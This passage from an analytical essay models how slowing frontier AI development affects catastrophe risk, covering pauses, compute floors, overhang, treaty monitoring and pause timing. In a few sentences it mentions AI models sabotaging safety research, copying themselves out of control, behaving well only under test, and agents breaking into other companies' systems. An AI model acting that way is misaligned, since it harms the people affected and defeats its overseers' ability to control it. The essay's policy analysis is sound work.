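The first integral is the total state hazard, which grows as development slows because the developer spends more months at each level. The second is the total step hazard, which is the same at any speed. A slower path to the same endpoint is therefore more dangerous, unless the extra time produces protection (a higher S) or information that leads somebody to change course.

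Suppose a developer takes twice as long over every part of the curve, 36 months instead of 18. At the original speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, which corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39, split equally between state and step hazard. If safety research achieves nothing, halving the speed doubles the state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged. The total hazard rises to 2.08, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 87.5 percent.

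If safety research keeps its usual share and is as productive as Gan assumed, the same slowdown cuts the risk from 75 percent to about 43 percent. At half that productivity the risk is 66 percent, and at about 30 percent of the assumed productivity the slowdown no longer lowers the risk. (These figures follow from Gan's formulas, with the hazards adjusted so that full speed always carries a 75 percent risk.) So slowing down can lower the risk even if safety research is much less productive than Gan assumed, though this particular slowdown would overrun the 12-month lead by six months.

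### If safety research achieves nothing

Gan runs the same test on two rules that the AI Futures Project proposed. *Compute floors* reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, which in Gan's version leaves 7.7 percent for capability research instead of the usual 50. A *waiting period* keeps a new model out of capability research until it reaches a set age, which is 21 months in this test. Gan set both rules so that the longest delay in reaching any capability level is 12 months.

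With no useful safety research, the floors raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and the waiting period raises it by 16.8. Both add the same delay, but at different points on the curve. The floors slow development most at the start, when models are still fairly safe. They cut speed to about 40 percent of normal at first, but computing power keeps growing, and near the top of the scale the developer reaches almost 80 percent of the speed it would otherwise have had at that level. The waiting period slows research most when capability has just been rising fastest, so it adds months near the end, where the state hazard is highest.

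The next table gives the change in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points, as safety research becomes more productive. The risk at full speed is 75 percent in every row.

| Safety productivity | Compute floors | Waiting period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | +5.4 | +16.8 |
| A quarter of the assumed level | −15.3 | +12.1 |
| Half | −34.7 | +6.4 |
| As assumed | −58.6 | −6.8 |

The floors help even if safety research is only slightly effective. But much of their advantage comes from raising safety research from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, rather than from slowing development. In the same scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research without slowing development cuts the probability by 29 percentage points, and this transfer does no harm if safety research is useless.

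The waiting period is less likely to help. It raises the risk if safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumed, and it makes almost no difference if half of what researchers learn no longer applies by the time the strongest models arrive. The main scenario assumes that the state hazard ends once top-expert-dominating AI arrives. If the hazard continues instead, what researchers learn during the waiting period also offers protection after that AI arrives, and waiting cuts the probability by about 30 percentage points.

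In the no-research case, the floors and the waiting period still raise the risk when the full-speed takeoff takes twice as long, 36 months. The floors add 1.7 points and the waiting period adds 14.5. Early pauses are an exception and lower the risk a little even if researchers learn nothing, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the developer then spends less time at the dangerous levels.

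That last result depends on step hazard being strictly proportional to speed. If doubling the speed more than doubles the monthly danger of training new models, Gan's figures understate the risk of rushing after a pause and omit a benefit of slowing down.

### Risk and the speed of progress

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, leave open whether that proportionality holds. They study technology as a whole and the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss. In their model, the monthly danger from what they call transition risk, which is close to step hazard, rises with speed to some power, ζ (zeta). A faster society spends less time on each advance, so the danger per advance varies with speed to the power ζ − 1. Slowing down therefore makes each advance safer if ζ is above 1 and riskier if ζ is below 1. If ζ is 1, as in Gan's model, speed makes no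 difference.

ζ could plausibly be above 1 for AI, because a company that trains several new models at once has fewer people watching each of them and may not discover one model's failures until it has started work on the next. But nobody has estimated ζ, and it alone would justify slowing down only if it were fairly large. With hazard split evenly between state and step, as in Gan's scenario, a value of 2 isn't enough. Half speed would halve the total step hazard but double the state hazard, raising the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 82 percent. With ζ at 3, the safest speed is about 79 percent of full speed, which lowers the chance only from 75 to 73 percent.

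The two authors go further for state risk and argue that faster is normally safer. If the danger in any year depends only on the technology that exists, humanity has to pass through each dangerous stage once, and moving faster shortens the time spent in each. Stopping altogether is the worst case, because at any constant level of danger above zero, catastrophe is certain if the wait is long enough. They illustrate this by imagining the world reset to 1924. The danger per year might be lower, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

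They add the economic argument that a richer society has more to lose and gives up less by spending on safety, so the danger first rises with technology and then falls as people pay to reduce it. Growth brings the safer period forward. The effect is modest in their simulation, where the danger today is 0.1 percent a year. Jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-term survival, which is about 65 percent, by roughly 0.7 percentage points.

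This result assumes that every technology affecting the danger speeds up together, so it isn't an argument against slowing AI in particular. A rule for frontier AI slows one technology while law, computer security, vaccines and public understanding continue to advance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of how much that can matter. Suppose the danger at any time is proportional to the level of technology, but safeguards that improve with time divide it by the square of the time elapsed. If technology grows with the square root of time, the total hazard is finite and humanity may survive. If it grows with time to the power 1.5, the safeguards improve too slowly, the total hazard is infinite, and catastrophe is certain.

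Whether slowing AI helps therefore depends partly on which safeguards need calendar time and which need better AI. Passing a law, negotiating a treaty or building a secure data centre mostly takes time, although AI can speed up parts of the work. Research on how to control a very capable model may have to wait for a model close to it, as Bostrom argues. A slowdown allows more laws, treaties and secure data centres to be in place by the time AI reaches a given capability level, but it may delay the research on control.

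In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". This supports the view that growth can be too slow, but a regulator couldn't use it to determine whether AI companies in 2026 are moving faster or slower than the safest speed.

### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

A slowdown can also help by producing information, even if safety research has found no way to make the models safer. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes two ways to learn about a technology. People learn *by doing* when they scale it up and see what happens, but this may commit them to something dangerous. They learn *by waiting* when they keep it at the same scale and side effects emerge over time, though this delays the benefits.

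Waiting for information lowers the risk only if someone would act on it. Suppose the next capability level has a 10 percent chance of being disastrous, and waiting three months would reveal the danger half the time. A developer who would then stop has cut the chance of disaster from the next level to 5 percent. But running the current model for three more months carries its own risk. In Gan's scenario, without further safety research, that risk is about 3 percentage points at month 10 and about 7 at month 13, so the wait is worthwhile at month 10 but harmful at month 13.

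In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a regulator faces one company that builds a technology which may turn out good or bad. The company can't reverse its progress. It knows at least as much as the regulator, and it cares less about the harm or captures more of the gains than society does. The regulator could tax progress, set a fixed cap on it, or impose an *adaptive speed limit*, which is a cap that changes as information comes in. The company pays nothing if it stays below the cap and faces an infinite penalty if it goes above it.

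In their first theorem, the regulator works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology directly, and uses that path as the cap. No other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly what it wants.

In outline, the proof is that the cap stops a company from going too fast, and a company that chooses to go slower must have seen bad news or think the next piece of news is worth waiting for. Since the company worries less about harm than society does, society would want that caution too. The regulator can therefore let the company go slower, and at worst will get the path it would have chosen itself.

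The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep to its policy. A regulator may announce a rule and later want to change it because it has learned something, the technology has advanced, or the company has behaved strategically to get a softer rule. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both has the best worst-case guarantee and leaves the regulator no reason to switch. It therefore needs no binding promise, which is an advantage in a field where Anthropic has already revised its own commitments several times.

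It is easy to read too much into these results, because they assume the regulator can solve what the authors call the direct control problem. The solution to that problem is the path that serves as the cap. To find it, the regulator would need to know how likely the technology is to be dangerous, how fast evidence will arrive and how to value the benefits of continuing. Most of the difficulty in setting a safety margin lies in working out these things. The authors acknowledge that they leave open where the limits should be and how anyone would enforce them.

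The analysis also assumes there is only one company. If a second developer or another country can build the same technology, holding that company to its cap may only change who reaches the dangerous level first. The second theorem applies only if the regulator's aims stay the same, and an election or a lobbying campaign can change them.

The theorems support a hard cap that responds to evidence over a tax or a cap fixed in advance, but they do not support a gradual slowdown over a pause. An adaptive speed limit can stay flat for six months and then rise, which is a pause, or it can rise a little every month.

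Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider a technology that can change from bad to good while people wait, for instance because safety researchers solve a problem. They assume this is harder at larger scales. The theorems still hold, with a cap that allows for the chance of such a change. In early June 2026, they thought learning by doing had gone well so far and judged the 2023 call for a pause premature in hindsight, because further scaling had taught people a lot without causing significant harm. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, which also taught people a lot but did more harm.

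### When a slow approach gives warning

Environmental economists have studied a starker version of the problem, in which a lake, a fishery or the climate changes abruptly past some unknown limit. Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel's 1996 paper *Accounting for Global Warming Risks* analysed it for greenhouse emissions. In their model, the damaging event happens as soon as pollution crosses the unknown level. If nothing has happened yet, every level reached so far must be safe, so a society that holds its pollution steady is in no danger.

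In Gan's terms, a limit of that kind is pure step hazard, meaning that speed doesn't affect the chance of crossing it. In the earlier example, the danger threshold most likely lies at month 12 of full-speed progress, with a standard deviation of 3 months. If development has passed the month-9 level safely, the next three months' worth of progress has a 41 percent chance of crossing the threshold, whether the developer takes three months or six to make it. Going slower only postpones the crossing, unless someone uses the time to find the limit by other means or to make crossing it less harmful.

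Tsur and Zemel therefore found a range of pollution levels at which the best policy is to hold pollution steady. Raising it risks the event, and lowering it sacrifices output without making anyone safer. The equivalent for AI would be to stop inside the margin rather than go through it slowly.

*Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (Stephen Polasky, Aart de Zeeuw and Florian Wagener, 2011) studies a related case, in which managers harvest a resource that may suddenly start to grow more slowly. If heavier harvesting makes that shift more likely, they should harvest less. If the chance of a shift is the same whatever they do, they have no reason to hold back, and if the whole stock might vanish regardless, they should take more while they can. A developer who thinks a rival will soon cause the catastrophe anyway is likely to think the same way. This is another reason why a model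 without rivals can make restraint look easier than it is.

All of this changes if the consequences arrive late. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Adding realism to risks* (2019) explains that the impacts of a risky event may come long after the event itself. *Inertia Risk* (Crépin and Nævdal, 2020) models catastrophes in which the hazard takes time to respond to physical conditions, as it may when the climate warms slowly after emissions rise. In standard models, the probability that catastrophe ever happens tends to be either 0 or 1, because staying at a risky level forever eventually leads to catastrophe. With a delay, the probability can lie anywhere in between, and it can depend on the route taken as well as the level reached.

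When failures appear only after a delay, having survived so far is much weaker evidence of safety, because a developer may already have crossed the threshold without knowing it. The delay also makes speed matter, since speed determines how much further development goes before the first signs appear. Suppose the threshold is at 0.35 on Gan's curve and serious failures take three months to show up. At full speed, the developer has reached 0.60 by then, an overshoot of 0.25. At half speed, it has reached only 0.45, an overshoot of 0.10.

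The smaller overshoot helps if the harm builds gradually or if somebody can still reverse it. A company that finds its model sabotaging safety research can withdraw the model and check the affected work, and it will have less to check if it has not trained any successors. If crossing the threshold means a model has already copied itself out of the company's control, a warning three months later comes too late at either speed.

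Some evidence from 2026 suggests that AI systems show usable warning signs. OpenAI noticed its long-running model's new failures during limited internal use, early enough to withdraw access. It found them by using the model, so a developer that trained more slowly but gave each model no more internal use might not have found them any sooner. Other dangers could stay hidden much longer, because thieves who copy a model's weights have good reason to conceal the theft, and a model that recognises tests may behave well until it has a consequential opportunity to misbehave.

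A developer who wants to approach the threshold gradually can use the delay before failures appear to set a rough upper limit on speed. If problems usually take three months of use to surface, three months of progress at the chosen speed should fit inside the safety margin, with room left for the time it takes to stop. If the curve steepens as Gan's does, a speed that meets this condition at month 10 will no longer meet it a few months later unless the developer keeps slowing down.

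## Taking the delay in one pause or spreading it out

A developer that can delay for only a fixed total time can take all of the delay at one capability level or spread it over many. The better choice depends on the *critical window*, the range of capability just below the dangerous level, where extra time for safety work is most useful. Nobody knows exactly where that range lies, and a developer may not recognise it even while in it.

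### Twelve months and four blocks

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Twelve months of full-speed progress are divided into four blocks of three months. One block is the critical window, with each equally likely to be it, and extra time in the other three has no benefit. The developer can add 12 months of delay in total, either by pausing for 12 months in the block it guesses is critical or by going at half speed throughout, so that every block takes six months.

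The pause has a 25 percent chance of adding 12 useful months and a 75 percent chance of adding none. Going at half speed is certain to add three. Both options add three useful months on average, so spreading the delay out only removes the uncertainty. A developer could also pick two blocks as its guess and go through both at a third of full speed, which adds six months to each.

Whether the gamble is worth taking depends on how the value of extra time grows with the amount added. If researchers try their most promising ideas first, the early months do the most good. Value might then grow with the square root of the time added, which would make twelve months worth only twice as much as three. But some safety work may be useless until it is finished, so the last column shows the chance of getting at least six extra months in the window.

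| Use of the 12 months | Months added in the window | Average value (square root) | Chance of at least six months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause in one block | 12 or none | 0.87 | 25% |
| One-third speed in two blocks | 6 or none | 1.22 | 50% |
| Half speed throughout | 3 | 1.73 | 0% |

With square-root value, if the developer has a chance p of guessing the right block, the pause is worth p × √12 and half speed is worth √3. The pause is therefore worth more only when p is above one half. When p is one quarter, half speed is worth twice as much as the pause.

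The six-month requirement reverses the ranking. The pause now has a 25 percent chance of success, while half speed has none because it gives every block too little time. Slowing down over two blocks does better than either. When safety work needs a minimum amount of time, the developer should spread the delay over as many blocks as it can while still giving each one enough.

These figures count only the months the delay adds. Including the three months the developer spends in the window even at full speed weakens the case for spreading out the delay. Half speed is then worth only 8 percent more than the pause under the square root, and the pause is better if the guess is right more than about a third of the time.

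### If early work keeps its value

The example also assumes that work done before the window is useless once development reaches it. If that work keeps its full value, a pause in the first block provides 12 useful months wherever the window lies, so the developer no longer has to guess. Half speed provides between 3 and 12 useful months, with an average of 7.5, because any delay after the window has passed comes too late to help.

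With square-root value, pausing in the first block becomes better than half speed once about 17 percent of earlier work stays useful. If half stays useful, the early pause also meets the six-month requirement every time.

This is much of why early pauses do so well in Gan's model, where safety knowledge keeps its full value unless stated otherwise. The model's 12-month pause moves research computing into safety work, and the developer then follows its original path. This pause works best at the very start of the curve, where it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. The best starting date stays the same even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the curve. It moves to month 9 only if half of what researchers know also stops applying as capability rises. In that case, waiting until month 9 leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for pausing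 at once.

Gan also finds that a pause of this kind should either last as long as the lead allows or not happen at all. Research during the pause makes the current model safer to hold, so if the first month was worth taking, the next one is too. This result leaves out lost services to customers and assumes that development later resumes at its old pace. It also leaves out the main reason to spread the delay out, which is to keep some in reserve for a danger that nobody has recognised yet.

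### Why a short early pause may add no useful time

Felipe Calero (2026), in *How Should You Slow Down AI Progress If It Becomes Necessary?*, argues against short early pauses. If a six-month pause ends well before the critical window, development reaches the window six months later but goes through it at the usual speed. The pause therefore doesn't slow progress during the period when slowing it would help.

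A pause that ends before the window may leave less time in it than no pause would. Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so development can move faster than usual afterwards and may still be catching up when it reaches the window. Calero expects the loss of time to be larger after a longer or stricter pause, and smaller if the window is further away, because development then has time to finish catching up.

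If the critical window is the stretch from 0.21 to 0.35 on the capability scale, then by Gan's formulas it lasts three months at full speed. A developer that pauses for six months at the start of the curve and then resumes with all the computing power it has gained gets through that stretch in about two and a half months. After a 12-month pause, it takes two months.

Calero concludes that a slowdown should begin before the window and continue until development is through it. The restriction should also be adjustable, since nobody will know exactly when development has entered or left the window. More time in the window gives thieves longer to steal a powerful model and other developers longer to reproduce it, so slowing down there could do more harm than good if nobody does useful safety work in the meantime.

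Calero would still accept a full pause in some circumstances:

- Harm rises very abruptly with capability.
- Safety work gets only a little more useful as danger approaches.
- No good early indicators show where the danger lies.
- Preparation takes so long that only a complete stop provides enough time.

The six-month requirement in the four-block example is a small case of the last condition. The second condition involves the same disagreement about early work. Someone who thinks most of what researchers learn from today's models will carry over to later ones has little reason to save the delay for later.

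### Slowing down, stopping and rising again

A developer can change speed during the period. Calero suggests the best policy may be to slow down on the way into the critical window, pause there for a while, and then let capability rise slowly.

Slowing down is useful because it leaves time to notice the window. Suppose that in the four-block example the developer sees signs of the window three months after entering it, perhaps because the model begins to fail in a new way during internal use. At full speed, development would be leaving the window by then, but at half speed it is only halfway through, so the developer can stop and use all its remaining delay there. This adds 12, 9, 6 or 3 useful months, depending on which block is the window. The average is 7.5 months, two and a half times what either simple plan gives. If the signs never appear, the developer still gets the three months that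 half speed provides.

The gain depends on reading the signs correctly. A false alarm in the first block would use nearly all the delay at the wrong time. The plan also works less well when the window comes late, because slowing down beforehand has already used up most of the delay.

The slow rise after the pause addresses the diminishing returns of studying one model. After enough months, researchers will have learned most of what they can from it, and further progress may require a somewhat stronger one. The critical window has then effectively moved to a higher capability level. A developer that wants to stay in the window has to save some of the delay for the slow rise, which makes the pause shorter.

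The AI Futures Project would put the pause first because a complete halt is the simplest rule to write and enforce. It could serve as a stopgap while the government trains auditors and learns to measure capability. Development would then resume under limits that are harder to administer. If catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away, the group might skip the pause.

*What About AI Slowdowns Instead of Pauses?* (2026) proposes many small delays rather than one large one. Each company would delay its next major release by two weeks, then each later release by a little longer, up to an agreed limit such as 12 or 24 weeks. If an outsider didn't go along with the slowdown, everyone could shorten the delays again. The essay compares this to nuclear arms control, where the New START treaty gave the United States and Russia seven years to meet its central limits. Small reciprocal steps are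 easier to agree on because nobody gives up much at once, and release dates are easy to check. But the rule covers only releases, so a company could keep training stronger models internally without slowing down. To add time in the critical window, the agreement would also have to cover training and internal use.

### How overhang builds up

All of these plans build up overhang, because a limit on training doesn't stop chipmakers from building faster chips or researchers from finding more efficient methods. Both make the forbidden model cheaper to train. Investors may also be willing to put in more money, because the same spending would buy a more capable model. A commenter on *Against "Argument from Overhang Risk"* (2024) estimated that if each of three chip generations quadrupled performance, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing after a three-year pause.

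Overhang was a central objection in the 2023 debate about pausing AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of that debate, reports that the organisers could find nobody to defend a simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter asking for one. Most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next large training run anyway, so the pause might not have delayed anything. If it had, companies would then have made six months of hardware gains in a single jump. Gradual progress lets developers find and fix problems in fairly simple systems, and a jump would have removed that opportunity.

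Several participants preferred a "surgical pause", which would begin just before AI became dangerous and last slightly less than the lead over the nearest rival. This is the single pause at the best-guess moment, and it has the same weakness. Nora Belrose, in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, opposed any pause, partly because it would make a sudden takeoff more likely, in which one or a few AIs gain immense power.

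Spreading the delay out makes overhang build up more slowly but doesn't eliminate it. In Gan's scenario, computing power keeps growing under any rule. A developer that has fallen 12 months behind its full-speed schedule therefore has four times the computing power it would otherwise have had at that capability level, whether it lost those months in one pause or at half speed. If the restriction ended then, its research would run at twice the normal pace for that level. A developer takes longer to fall 12 months behind at half speed than in a pause, so there is less overhang if the rule collapses early.

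### Why overhang tempts people to cheat

Calero worries about overhang even if the restriction lasts until the safety work is done. As the forbidden capability gets cheaper, more companies and countries can reach it, and each would make a bigger jump in capability by breaking the rule. A regulator might eventually have to loosen the limit or restrict chip production and research directly, which would be far more costly. Limits on individual companies also mainly hold back the leaders, so more developers may be close together at the frontier when the limits end.

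In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers two countries that agree to pause while one is six months ahead. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it cheated on the first day, 8.6 months if it waited a year, and 5.7 months if it waited two. The visible gap in capability stays the same during the pause, but the follower gains more computing power to close it with. Cheating therefore becomes more tempting, and the leader has less time to detect it and respond.

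Shorter warning requires more intensive monitoring, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. In Gan's example this happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until at least month 31.8, and at twice the cost it could not begin. Even at the start, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement at the original monitoring cost. These dates depend on made-up values for what each country gains and loses, but the fall in warning time depends only on growing computing power and how the follower catches up.

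The agreement can last longer if both countries verifiably do the same amount of safety research, because that makes keeping to it safer and so more valuable. In the example, this extends the agreement to month 25.5. Negotiators could also tighten the detection standard over time or schedule an earlier restart.

### Whether progress would really catch up

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for Overhang* (2023) points out that a jump can happen only if the restriction ends suddenly or is easy to evade, and if progress can return to where it would have been. If progress only resumes at its old rate, a six-month pause delays everything by six months and causes no jump.

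After a pause, AI developers would probably make up some of the lost time but not all of it. Better chips would be available even if nobody had trained a large model during the pause. But companies also learn from each training run, so a very large run goes better if they have recently done one a tenth of the size. Successful models also bring in revenue, investment, skilled staff and data, and they help with the research itself. A pause would interrupt all of this.

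In *Gan's* agreement example, the follower catches up by copying and by using its growing computing power, so it may need less of this experience than a developer advancing the frontier would.

*Against "Argument from Overhang Risk"* adds that overhang is a side effect of delay. A pause backfires only if the rebound is so fast that safety research ends up further behind at each capability level than it would have been without the pause. That is possible, but the essay argues that we should start by assuming it won't happen. In Gan's model, the 12-month pause takes one month from the stretch between 0.21 and 0.35 and gives researchers a year before it. Pausing is worse than not pausing in that model only if the earlier year is worth very little.

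Little historical evidence supports a large rebound. Jeffrey Heninger looked for cases in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) and concluded that there were none. Heninger later examined navy tonnage from 1865 to 2011 and found what looked like overhang in the US navy between the world wars, and perhaps in the Italian navy, but not in the other great powers' navies. This is weak evidence about AI, because few technologies have been held back while their main input kept doubling every few months.

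Overhang may also shrink under a long restriction. Chipmakers cut costs by producing in volume and learning as they go, so lower demand can slow hardware progress. Calero suggests that a five-year limit on research computing could reduce demand enough to do this, but that a six-month pause would be too short. How much demand falls depends on the rule. If companies can sell the freed computing power to customers, as the AI Futures Project proposes, they have good reason to keep buying chips. The sales make the restriction cheaper for them, but the new chips keep the overhang growing.

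### When catching up lowers the risk

In Gan's model, an early pause lowers the risk slightly even if researchers learn nothing from it, because the developer later gets through the dangerous levels faster. A 12-month pause at the start of the curve lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75 to about 70 percent.

Waiting a year with the first, fairly safe model adds 0.028 to the total hazard, while moving faster through the later levels removes 0.201. The pause delays the end of the curve by only about five months. If the pause starts later, the developer waits with a more dangerous model, and a pause starting at month 12.8 or later adds more risk than it removes.

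The calculation sets Trammell and Aschenbrenner's exponent ζ to 1, which assumes that rushing doesn't make any advance more dangerous. But the usual worry about overhang is that rushing does add danger. After the pause, the developer crosses the upper half of the scale about 35 to 40 percent faster than normal. If ζ is 2, that extra speed turns the 4.7-point fall into a rise of about 2.7 points. By Gan's formulas, the benefit disappears when ζ reaches about 1.6.

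Because ζ is unknown, the result is a poor reason to pause early and then rush, but it does show that a fast rebound isn't always harmful. A rebound needs a specific way to cause harm, such as leaving staff too little time to test each model, and a regulator could partly guard against that by requiring the tests before each step.

### Lifting the restriction

A regulator can avoid most of the jump by lifting the restriction gradually. AI Impacts recommends raising a cap in steps rather than letting it expire, and deciding in advance what comes after it. A cap can end suddenly if the law runs out, a court strikes it down, the government changes its mind, or a rival's breakthrough causes alarm. The law could therefore include a schedule of rising caps that takes effect if the main restriction ends.

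In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Belrose argues that political pressure to lift a pause as soon as possible will grow as countries outside it catch up, which makes a gradual exit hard. In the same debate, Matthew Barnett warned of the opposite problem, that supposedly temporary bans can become permanent. He argued that a very long AI pause would either need increasingly harsh enforcement or collapse and release all its overhang at once. A schedule agreed at the outset would help with both problems. Calero suggests one that tightens or loosens the limit by default unless officials override it, so that slow decisions don't leave it stuck.

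The schedule should still depend on evidence. Each step should be smaller than the safety margin and followed by enough internal use for failures to show up. The developer then only has to show that its safeguards will work at the next level, which requires much less guesswork than showing they will work for every future model. Calero would let companies use more research computing once a regulator approved their safety case, which would also give them a commercial reason to do the safety work.

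Someone also has to decide what happens if the evidence doesn't come. AI 2040: Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international agreement, would pause development at top-expert-dominating AI in the mid-2030s. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox write that the pause could continue indefinitely if researchers had not solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Resuming would then depend on the evidence, but a longer pause would also leave more time for secret projects.

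The size of the jump also depends on what companies have stockpiled. Plan A would use tradable permits to limit the growth of countries' computing power to one doubling a year, which allows 32-fold growth over a five-year pause. At the pace in Gan's scenario, two doublings a year, computing power would grow more than a thousandfold over the same period.

Training data can build up too. The AI Futures Project warns that companies told to use all their computing power to serve customers could generate training data in advance, or have an outside firm generate it for them. It proposes that they agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data, including anything saved from serving customers.

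A regulator can also let the hardware accumulate and limit how much of it goes back into capability research. After a 12-month pause in Gan's scenario, giving capability research 12.5 percent of computing power instead of the usual 50 is enough for progress to follow its old path at the old pace, and the rest can go to safety research or customers. When researchers learn from the pause, this works better than rushing to catch up. The pause that cut the risk to 15 percent ended with this limit, while a similar one that began six weeks later and resumed at the full 50 percent left it at 20 percent. If researchers learn nothing, resuming at the old pace raises the risk by 0.7 points and forgoes the 4.7-point reduction that catching up would have brought. That is a fairly small loss in exchange for protection against the chance that rushing is dangerous.

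The 12.5 percent figure allows for better hardware but not for better algorithms. In Anthropic's illustration of ordinary progress, effective compute, which counts both, grows ninefold in a year. If all that progress continued during a 12-month pause, the research share would have to fall to about 5.6 percent to keep the old pace. Algorithms are harder to count than chips, so the regulator would have to start with a low share, measure how fast capability rises, and adjust the share accordingly.

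## Choosing when to begin

A developer that spreads its delay over many months still has to choose when to begin. Gan's model puts a value on a month of delay at any point on the curve by comparing the danger still ahead with the danger of holding the current AI model for longer.

### What a month of delay is worth

Suppose a developer stops for a short time at some month on Gan's curve, keeps doing safety research, and then continues along the same path at the same pace. Three quantities determine whether stopping was worthwhile:

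- A is the hazard still ahead, meaning all the state and step hazard between that month and the end of the curve.
- w is the hazard of standing still, which is the monthly state hazard of the current model after allowing for what safety researchers already know.
- m is the safety knowledge gained in each month of the pause.

A short stop of d months adds w × d to the total hazard. It also adds m × d to safety knowledge, which multiplies every later hazard by e^(−m × d), or roughly 1 − m × d. That saves m × A × d. Dividing by d gives the net saving per month:

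value of a month = m·A − w

Delay lowers the risk when m·A is larger than w. In a longer pause, what researchers learn in the early months makes the later months safer. For a pause of δ months, Gan derives the exact saving:

hazard saved = (1 − e^(−mδ))/m × (m·A − w)

The first factor, which can be read as the pause's effective length, is always positive, so the length of a pause changes the size of its effect but not whether it helps. Twelve months of research at the usual share of computing power count as about 7.5 months.

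The next table follows from Gan's formulas, assuming safety research keeps its usual share and stays equally productive throughout. The total hazard at full speed is 1.386, which corresponds to the scenario's 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

| Month | Hazard ahead (A) | Benefit of a month (m·A) | Cost of a month (w) | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | +0.117 |
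| 6 | 1.344 | 0.116 | 0.005 | +0.111 |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | +0.088 |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | +0.039 |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

A one-month pause helps most at the start, when it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 72 percent. The benefit shrinks slowly for a year, then quickly, and reaches zero at month 15.9. By then the hazard ahead has fallen by only a third, but the hazard during a pause has risen about 35-fold. A one-month pause at month 17 raises the chance of catastrophe to 78 percent, because the developer spends another month with a very dangerous model and little of the curve remains for the new knowledge to make safer.

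When stopping becomes harmful depends on how the developer uses the time. If it moves its capability-research computing into safety, it learns about twice as fast, and stopping helps until month 16.7. If it sends all its computing power to customers, it learns at half the usual speed, and stopping helps only until month 14.8.

### When waiting can be better

Gan's 12-month safety pause should start well after month 0 only if safety research becomes more productive as models improve and early knowledge also stops applying to later models. The next table shows the effect of each change alone and of both together.

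| Assumption | Best start | Cut in risk if the pause starts at once | Cut at the best start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant productivity, all knowledge kept | Month 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Productivity triples by the end | Month 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Half of knowledge lost by the end | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Both changes | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

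Tripled research productivity alone doesn't justify waiting, because a pause at the start already removes 89 percent of all later hazard, leaving little for more productive research to remove. If half of what researchers know stops applying by the end of the curve, the same early pause removes only two thirds of the hazard there, so better-timed research can reduce it further.

With both changes, a month of research at month 9.2 produces 22 percent more knowledge than one at the start, and 14 percent more of it survives to any later point. Together, these effects give 39 percent more protection. The developer loses little by waiting, since less than 6 percent of the full-speed hazard falls in the first nine months. Even so, waiting gains only 3.1 percentage points.

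Waiting has a larger advantage when takeoff is slower. If the full-speed path takes 36 months instead of 18 and both changes apply, the best time to start a pause is month 26.1. Starting the pause then cuts the risk by 50.0 points, compared with 43.8 for starting immediately.

### What a wrong date costs

Gan's formulas give these chances of catastrophe for a 12-month pause, depending on when it starts. Without a pause, the chance is 75 percent in both columns.

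| Start of the pause | Constant productivity, all knowledge kept | Productivity triples, half of knowledge lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Month 0 | 15% | 30% |
| Month 6 | 19% | 28% |
| Month 9 | 23% | 27% |
| Month 12 | 31% | 29% |
| Month 15 | 50% | 40% |
| Month 17 | 81% | 67% |

Even in the right-hand column, which assumes the conditions that favour waiting, starting too late adds far more risk than starting too early. Starting nine months before the best date adds about 3 points of risk, while starting six months after it adds about 13 and starting eight months after it adds about 40.

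Uncertainty about the date is therefore a reason to aim earlier than the date that seems best. Suppose a regulator is equally likely to start three months before or after its target date. In the right-hand column, the average risk is then 33 percent when aiming for month 12 and 28 percent when aiming for month 9. Without the timing error, the risks for the two dates would differ by only 2 points.

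Month 0 is the arrival of the Automated Coder, so "early" means early in the takeoff, and the table doesn't show whether a pause years before that would help. The comparison also gives the developer 12 months of delay no matter when the delay starts. If an early pause leads the public to refuse a later one, or a rival catches up in the meantime, starting too early is worse than the table shows.

### A ceiling can rule out an early start

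Starting early can also fail if the regulator has promised a *risk ceiling*, a cap on the hazard in any one month. A pause may greatly reduce the total risk but still leave the last few models above the cap.

Gan works through this for the case in the right-hand column above. Under a ceiling of 0.15 a month, which is about a 14 percent chance of catastrophe per month, only a pause that starts between months 13.5 and 15.8 keeps the risk within the ceiling. A pause at the start would have to last 23.5 months to protect the final models, because research is still unproductive at that point and much of the knowledge fades, but the lead allows only 12 months. A pause after month 15.8 comes too late because the developer has already exceeded the ceiling.

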